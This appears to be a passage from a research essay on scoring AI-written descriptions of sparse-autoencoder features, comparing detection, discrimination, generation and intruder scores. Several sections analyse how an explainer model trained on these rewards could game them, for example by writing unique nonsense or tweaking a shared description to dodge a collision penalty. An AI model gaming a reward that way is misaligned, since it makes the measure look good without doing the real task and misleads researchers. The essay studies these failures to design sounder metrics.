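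McCann's estimate that discrimination scoring costs roughly 32 times as much as detection scoring is right only if a whole detection score costs as much as judging one pair. The estimate uses eight neighbours and four pairs each, which gives 32 pairs, or 64 texts to judge. For detection, the cost estimate by Paulo and colleagues assumes 100 texts per feature, with five in each prompt, which takes 20 prompts. Discrimination scoring would need 64 prompts if each text had its own, but only 13 if five texts shared a prompt.

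The small number of pairs does not look like a problem here either. With 32 independent pairs per description, the standard error of the difference between the two river scores would be about 0.04, a tenth of the difference.

### Which neighbours?

McCann conjectures that descriptions would rank in much the same order however the neighbours were chosen, but hasn't tested this. There is reason to doubt it, because Jaccard similarity is high only when two features are active on the same texts. A feature for African rivers and one for European rivers would coincide only when a text mentioned both. The two "colour" features described earlier were so rarely active together that their similarity is only about 0.02. A search by Jaccard similarity would probably miss such pairs, even though giving them the same label loses more information than it does for features that usually fire together.

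If two features are active on exactly the same texts, there are no pairs to sample, which is reasonable because no description of when they fire could separate them. But there are also no pairs when one feature is nested inside the other. Every text that activates the feature for plural nouns in algebra also activates the one for plural nouns in general, so t⁺ doesn't exist, and the score can't be used to test one of the clearest cases of a harmful collision. An easy fix is to draw t⁺ from all the texts that activate f and require only that t⁻ activates g and not f.

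A harder problem is that a description can score well by stating only what separates the feature from the neighbours tested. If the feature responds to names of African rivers and the neighbours all respond to other rivers, "places in Africa" should score at least as well as "names of African rivers", because the judge has one fewer condition to check. Random negatives wouldn't expose the error either, since few of them mention an African place. The neighbours would have to include features for African cities and African lakes as well as for other rivers.

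No one has reported running discrimination scoring as McCann defines it. In the closest test, which EleutherAI tried in 2024, the negatives were texts that strongly activated the ten features whose directions were most similar to the target's. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, and recovered as the researchers drew the negatives from less similar features.

They warned that they hadn't removed texts that activated the target too. On those texts "active" is the right answer, but the test counts it as a mistake. If a share c of the negatives overlap in this way, even a perfect description with a perfect judge gets only:

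BA = 1 − c/2

If half of the negatives overlap, that is 0.75. Overlap alone could lower a perfect description's score to chance only if nearly every negative also activated the target. So some of the fall probably came from descriptions that really were too broad, but how much is unknown.

### Dividing by the size of the cluster

McCann also proposes collision-adjusted detection, which requires no further judging. It divides a description's detection score by the number of features with that description. If "plural nouns" scored 0.95 for one of the 101 features that share it, the adjusted score would be 0.0094.

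This penalty is far too large. A useless description scores about 0.5 on detection, and a description shared by two features can't score more than 0.5 after the division, even if it is perfect for both. An explainer would do at least as well by writing unique nonsense. It could do even better by adding a word to the shared description, since "plural nouns, typically" is a new string and would get the full 0.95.

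Some explainers would avoid the penalty without any training. Boggust and colleagues gave explainers several random samples of the same feature's activating texts and counted how often the descriptions were identical. The rate was 0.0% for a widely used prompt based on delphi's, 12.2% for an older prompt based on OpenAI's, and 33.6% for their own compact notation. An explainer that almost never produces the same description twice for one feature will also rarely produce identical descriptions for different features, however generic those descriptions are.

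Identical descriptions can also be useful. Two features in different layers of Gemma 2 2B respond to the word "Advertisement", and the notation describes them identically. Boggust and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes redundant features easy to find. Collision-adjusted detection would halve both features' scores, so an explainer would score higher if it invented a difference between them.

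A fairer version would group descriptions by meaning and count only features that are active on different texts. But someone would have to compare both meanings and activations, which would add work to a method that now needs very little.

### Harder negatives

The close negatives that Ma and colleagues use only have to resemble the activating sentences, so they don't have to come from another feature. McCann sees them as a fix for recall bias rather than for collision, but in the rivers example both methods would put the Danube in the test. Close negatives also work for nested features and for distinctions that no other feature in the SAE represents. However, they don't show which feature the description might be confused with.

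A few close negatives may be enough. In the river example, the generic description loses its lead when 8.9% of negatives mention other rivers:

| Close negatives among 20 | "names of rivers" | "names of African rivers" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.940 |

The judge reads no more texts than before, so the only added cost is the search for similar ones.

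How well this works depends on what "similar" means. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a search by topic might find few texts that contain the word "stop", so the description "the word stop" would still score well. EleutherAI suggested making negatives by editing the activating texts. Replacing the active word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature tests whether the description has the right word, and rewriting the surrounding text tests whether it has the right context. It also considered asking a language model to write counterexamples, but noted that models aren't good at writing text that almost contains a concept.

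They also mentioned searching for counterexamples with an embedding of the description. This could be harder for an explainer to defeat, because the negatives would change with the description. Searching for "names of rivers" would return the Danube, and searching for "places in Africa" would return Lagos. Embedding scores already use a description as a search query. Paulo and colleagues estimate that they cost $50 per 100,000 features, with 100 texts per feature. Searching a larger collection would cost more, though the texts would need embedding only once.

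An explainer could still score well with a description that is too narrow. The description "the Nile" would mostly bring up texts about the Nile, all of which activate the feature, so there would be few good counterexamples. The test therefore has to keep measuring how many activating texts the description covers.

Ma and colleagues also changed how descriptions are written, by splitting each one into components and having the explainer refine it step by step along a tree of alternatives. They report that both changes improved the descriptions. Their results support this way of writing descriptions and the use of close negatives as a test, but rewarding an explainer for rejecting close negatives would still need to be tested. The nearest precedent for such a reward is the penalty that Luo and colleagues used to make image captions more specific.

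### Setting a broad score against a narrow one

Another approach is to combine detection, which is lenient towards broad descriptions, with generation, which is lenient towards narrow ones. (Boggust and colleagues call detection and fuzzing "discrimination metrics", which have nothing to do with McCann's discrimination scoring.)

The table compares four descriptions of the African-river feature, again using invented numbers. The Nile is mentioned in 20% of activating texts, and the judge always recognises it. Some other African place is mentioned in 1% of random texts. Given the description "places in Africa", the judge accepts 95% of texts about African rivers and 8% of texts about other rivers. Of the texts generated from that description, 5% mention an African river.

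| Description | Detection, 1% of negatives about other rivers | Discrimination, other rivers as neighbours | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| names of rivers | 0.985 | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| places in Africa | 0.970 | 0.935 | 0.05 |
| the Nile | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.00 |
| names of African rivers | 0.950 | 0.910 | 1.00 |

None of the three scores puts the right description, "names of African rivers", alone in first place. Averaging detection and discrimination doesn't help, because "places in Africa" then beats it by 0.953 to 0.930. Averaging detection and generation puts it first, with 0.975 against 0.800 for the runner-up, "the Nile".

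For one feature that Paulo and colleagues examined, detection gave a lower score to a description that was too narrow. An explainer that had seen only the most strongly activating texts described the feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When it saw texts from the whole range of activations, its description also included words such as "buff" and "Buffy". The narrower description scored 0.74 on detection and the broader one 0.93. A generation score might well not have reflected this difference, since texts about buffers do activate the feature.

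But optimising both scores doesn't guarantee a balance. Balanced accuracy gives half its weight to activating texts, so if a narrower description misses another 10% of them, it loses only 0.05 on detection. If it gains more than 0.05 on generation, the average goes up. The explainer will therefore narrow its descriptions whenever that raises the combined score, and the weights the researchers choose determine how much gain in generation makes up for a loss in detection.

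The training algorithm can also cancel the benefit of combining the detection and generation scores. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group of candidates. Suppose researchers do this to each score separately before adding them, and a group contains only "names of rivers" and "names of African rivers". The generic description leads by 0.0355 on detection and the specific one leads by 0.80 on generation, but the division makes these leads equal, so the two descriptions tie. If researchers added the raw scores first, the specific description would stay well ahead.

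Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score whenever possible, because the scores have different weaknesses. But combining scores doesn't correct a weakness they share. Across 800 descriptions, detection scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with fuzzing scores and 0.71 with embedding scores. Detection, embedding and surprisal scores all use random non-activating texts, so "names of rivers" would still score well on an average of the three.

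*SAEExplainer* rewarded its explainer only for peak activations, and the explainer moved towards narrow descriptions. This would be a natural place to add a detection score to the reward and test whether coverage recovers without the descriptions becoming generic again.

### Stricter languages, longer descriptions and stricter judges

Boggust and colleagues designed a notation, called semantic regexes, that shows how broad a description is. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all the forms of a word, and a "field" matches a whole category, such as colours. For example, [:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:] covers "expected to" and "expects to". A modifier can restrict any of these to a context, such as politics.

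A program can check for an exact string such as "Hates" without making a judge's mistakes. EleutherAI had earlier suggested a similar grammar, in which an external program would verify descriptions such as "Activates on the token pizza in the context of crust". Categories and contexts still need a judge, so the notation wouldn't make "African" any easier to apply.

In the benchmark tests where the notation was no worse than ordinary language, the margin allowed was 5%. The gap between the two river descriptions is 3.55 percentage points, so a method that consistently wrote slightly more generic descriptions could pass or fail such a test without anyone learning why.

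Boggust and colleagues tested something closer to specificity in a study with people. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of GPT-2 features and asked for three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that wouldn't. They then subtracted the near miss's activation from the highest activation among the other three phrases. On 9 of 12 features, people did at least as well with the notation as with ordinary language. Someone given the description "names of rivers" would struggle with this task, because they would have no way to know that the Danube is a near miss.

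However, the researchers chose features for which both descriptions were already accurate, so the study doesn't establish that the notation makes explainers more specific. The notation is also so short that it can encourage generic descriptions. One feature was active on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its description in the notation was the category "musician", which wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate the feature.

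Longer descriptions have room for more detail, but the score still has to reward it. EleutherAI found that giving the explainer more information, or having it reason step by step, didn't significantly raise scores and tended to make descriptions vague. Paulo and colleagues want future scores to favour shorter descriptions. This would discourage padding but also help generic descriptions. A penalty of 0.01 per word would widen the lead of "names of rivers" from 0.0355 to 0.0455.

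An easier change is to tell the judge what to reject. Besides warning against vague words, *SAEVerbalizer* instructs the judge in its prompt to be conservative about broad comma-separated lists, and not to reward an explanation that gives only the topic of the whole sentence. These instructions may remove the least informative descriptions. But "names of rivers" contains no vague words or lists, and the judge sees only activating examples, so it would have to detect without help that every river in them is African.

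### Optimising less, and keeping one score back

Bazzani and Mossing limited their judge's influence by using its reward only in a short final phase of training. A detection reward could be used the same way. A shorter phase reduces how far the explainer can drift but doesn't change the direction, so it is still hard to know when to stop. In the simulated river curve, the detection score kept rising after the stricter score had peaked.

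A score that plays no part in training could reveal such a peak. Discrimination scoring would work for this even if it took too much compute to use as a reward, because researchers would need to score only a few hundred features for each saved version of the explainer. Choosing the version with the best held-out score also selects for that score, but choosing one of ten versions does so far more weakly than thousands of training steps would.

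The held-out score needs its own way of choosing neighbours and a judge unlike the one used in training. In the captioning experiments, the second matching model was too similar to the first to reveal the over-optimisation.

### Judging a feature without describing it

Some projects use descriptions only to measure how interpretable an SAE's features are. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) measures this without them. In its main test, intruder detection, the judge sees four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

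The two researchers took the test on 105 features and averaged 64%, or 78% on the texts with the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on about one in seven. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Language models tended to score lower than the researchers, which suggests the models weren't relying on patterns that people can't see.

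Intruder detection also works for models that don't process ordinary text. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. A feature counts as interpretable if the judge is right in at least half of 24 to 54 trials. A judge that guessed would do this well at most about one time in a thousand.

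Intruder scoring involves no explainer, so there are no descriptions to become generic. But the score doesn't help people who need descriptions, for example to search for a feature or to report what a circuit does. Developers could also start choosing SAEs by their intruder scores, which would favour features whose texts look obviously alike, such as those active on a single word.

The choice of intruder matters as much as the choice of negatives does in detection. Paulo and Belrose use intruders that activate some other feature, but not necessarily a similar one, so the test can be easy, as when four texts are about African rivers and the intruder is about contract law. In a harder version, all five texts activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. The judge's accuracy was close to chance when the strengths were similar, and no higher than 51% in the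 easiest case.

Intruders taken from neighbours could help to separate harmful collisions from harmless ones. Suppose a judge can pick out the Danube among four African rivers, but can't tell the same texts apart when it has only the description "names of rivers". Then the description must leave out a difference that is visible in the texts. If the judge fails both tests, there may be no difference that a short description could state, or the judge may be too weak.

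### An experiment to compare the repairs

Researchers could compare all of these repairs by extending the best-of-n test from the previous section. An explainer would write 100 descriptions for each of 500 features, and the researchers would use each score to pick winners from the same growing sets of candidates, so differences in the winners couldn't come from the explainer. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 70B, detection scores for all 50,000 descriptions would cost about $300.

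The scores to compare would be:

- detection with random negatives
- detection with a quarter of the negatives replaced by close ones
- discrimination scoring, with half credit for ties
- the average of detection and generation
- collision-adjusted detection, with cluster sizes taken from the winners of the previous round
- a random choice, as a control

The researchers would then use a judge from a different model family to test the winners on new texts. They would measure the true positive rate across all activation strengths, and the false positive rate on random texts, on neighbours' texts and on texts found by searching with the description. This final test should choose neighbours by a different method from the one used for discrimination scoring. The researchers would leave out any pair of features whose texts the judge can't tell apart even when given examples. For a smaller sample,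 people would write activating phrases and near misses, as in the study of semantic regexes.

If McCann is right about detection, the descriptions that score highest on it should match more of the neighbours' texts as the number of candidates grows. A successful change to the score would lower that rate without lowering the true positive rate. If both rates fell, the change would have made descriptions narrower, as one might expect from giving generation too much weight. If a score's winning descriptions avoided matching texts only from the kind of neighbour used to select them, they would have been fitted to the test.

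The most promising scores could then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the explainer can find strategies that don't appear among 100 candidates. It would be fairer to compare the trained explainers at equal KL divergence from the original than after equal numbers of training steps, because a score with larger gaps between explanations moves the explainer faster. The comparison would also include an explainer trained on shuffled scores, as a control.
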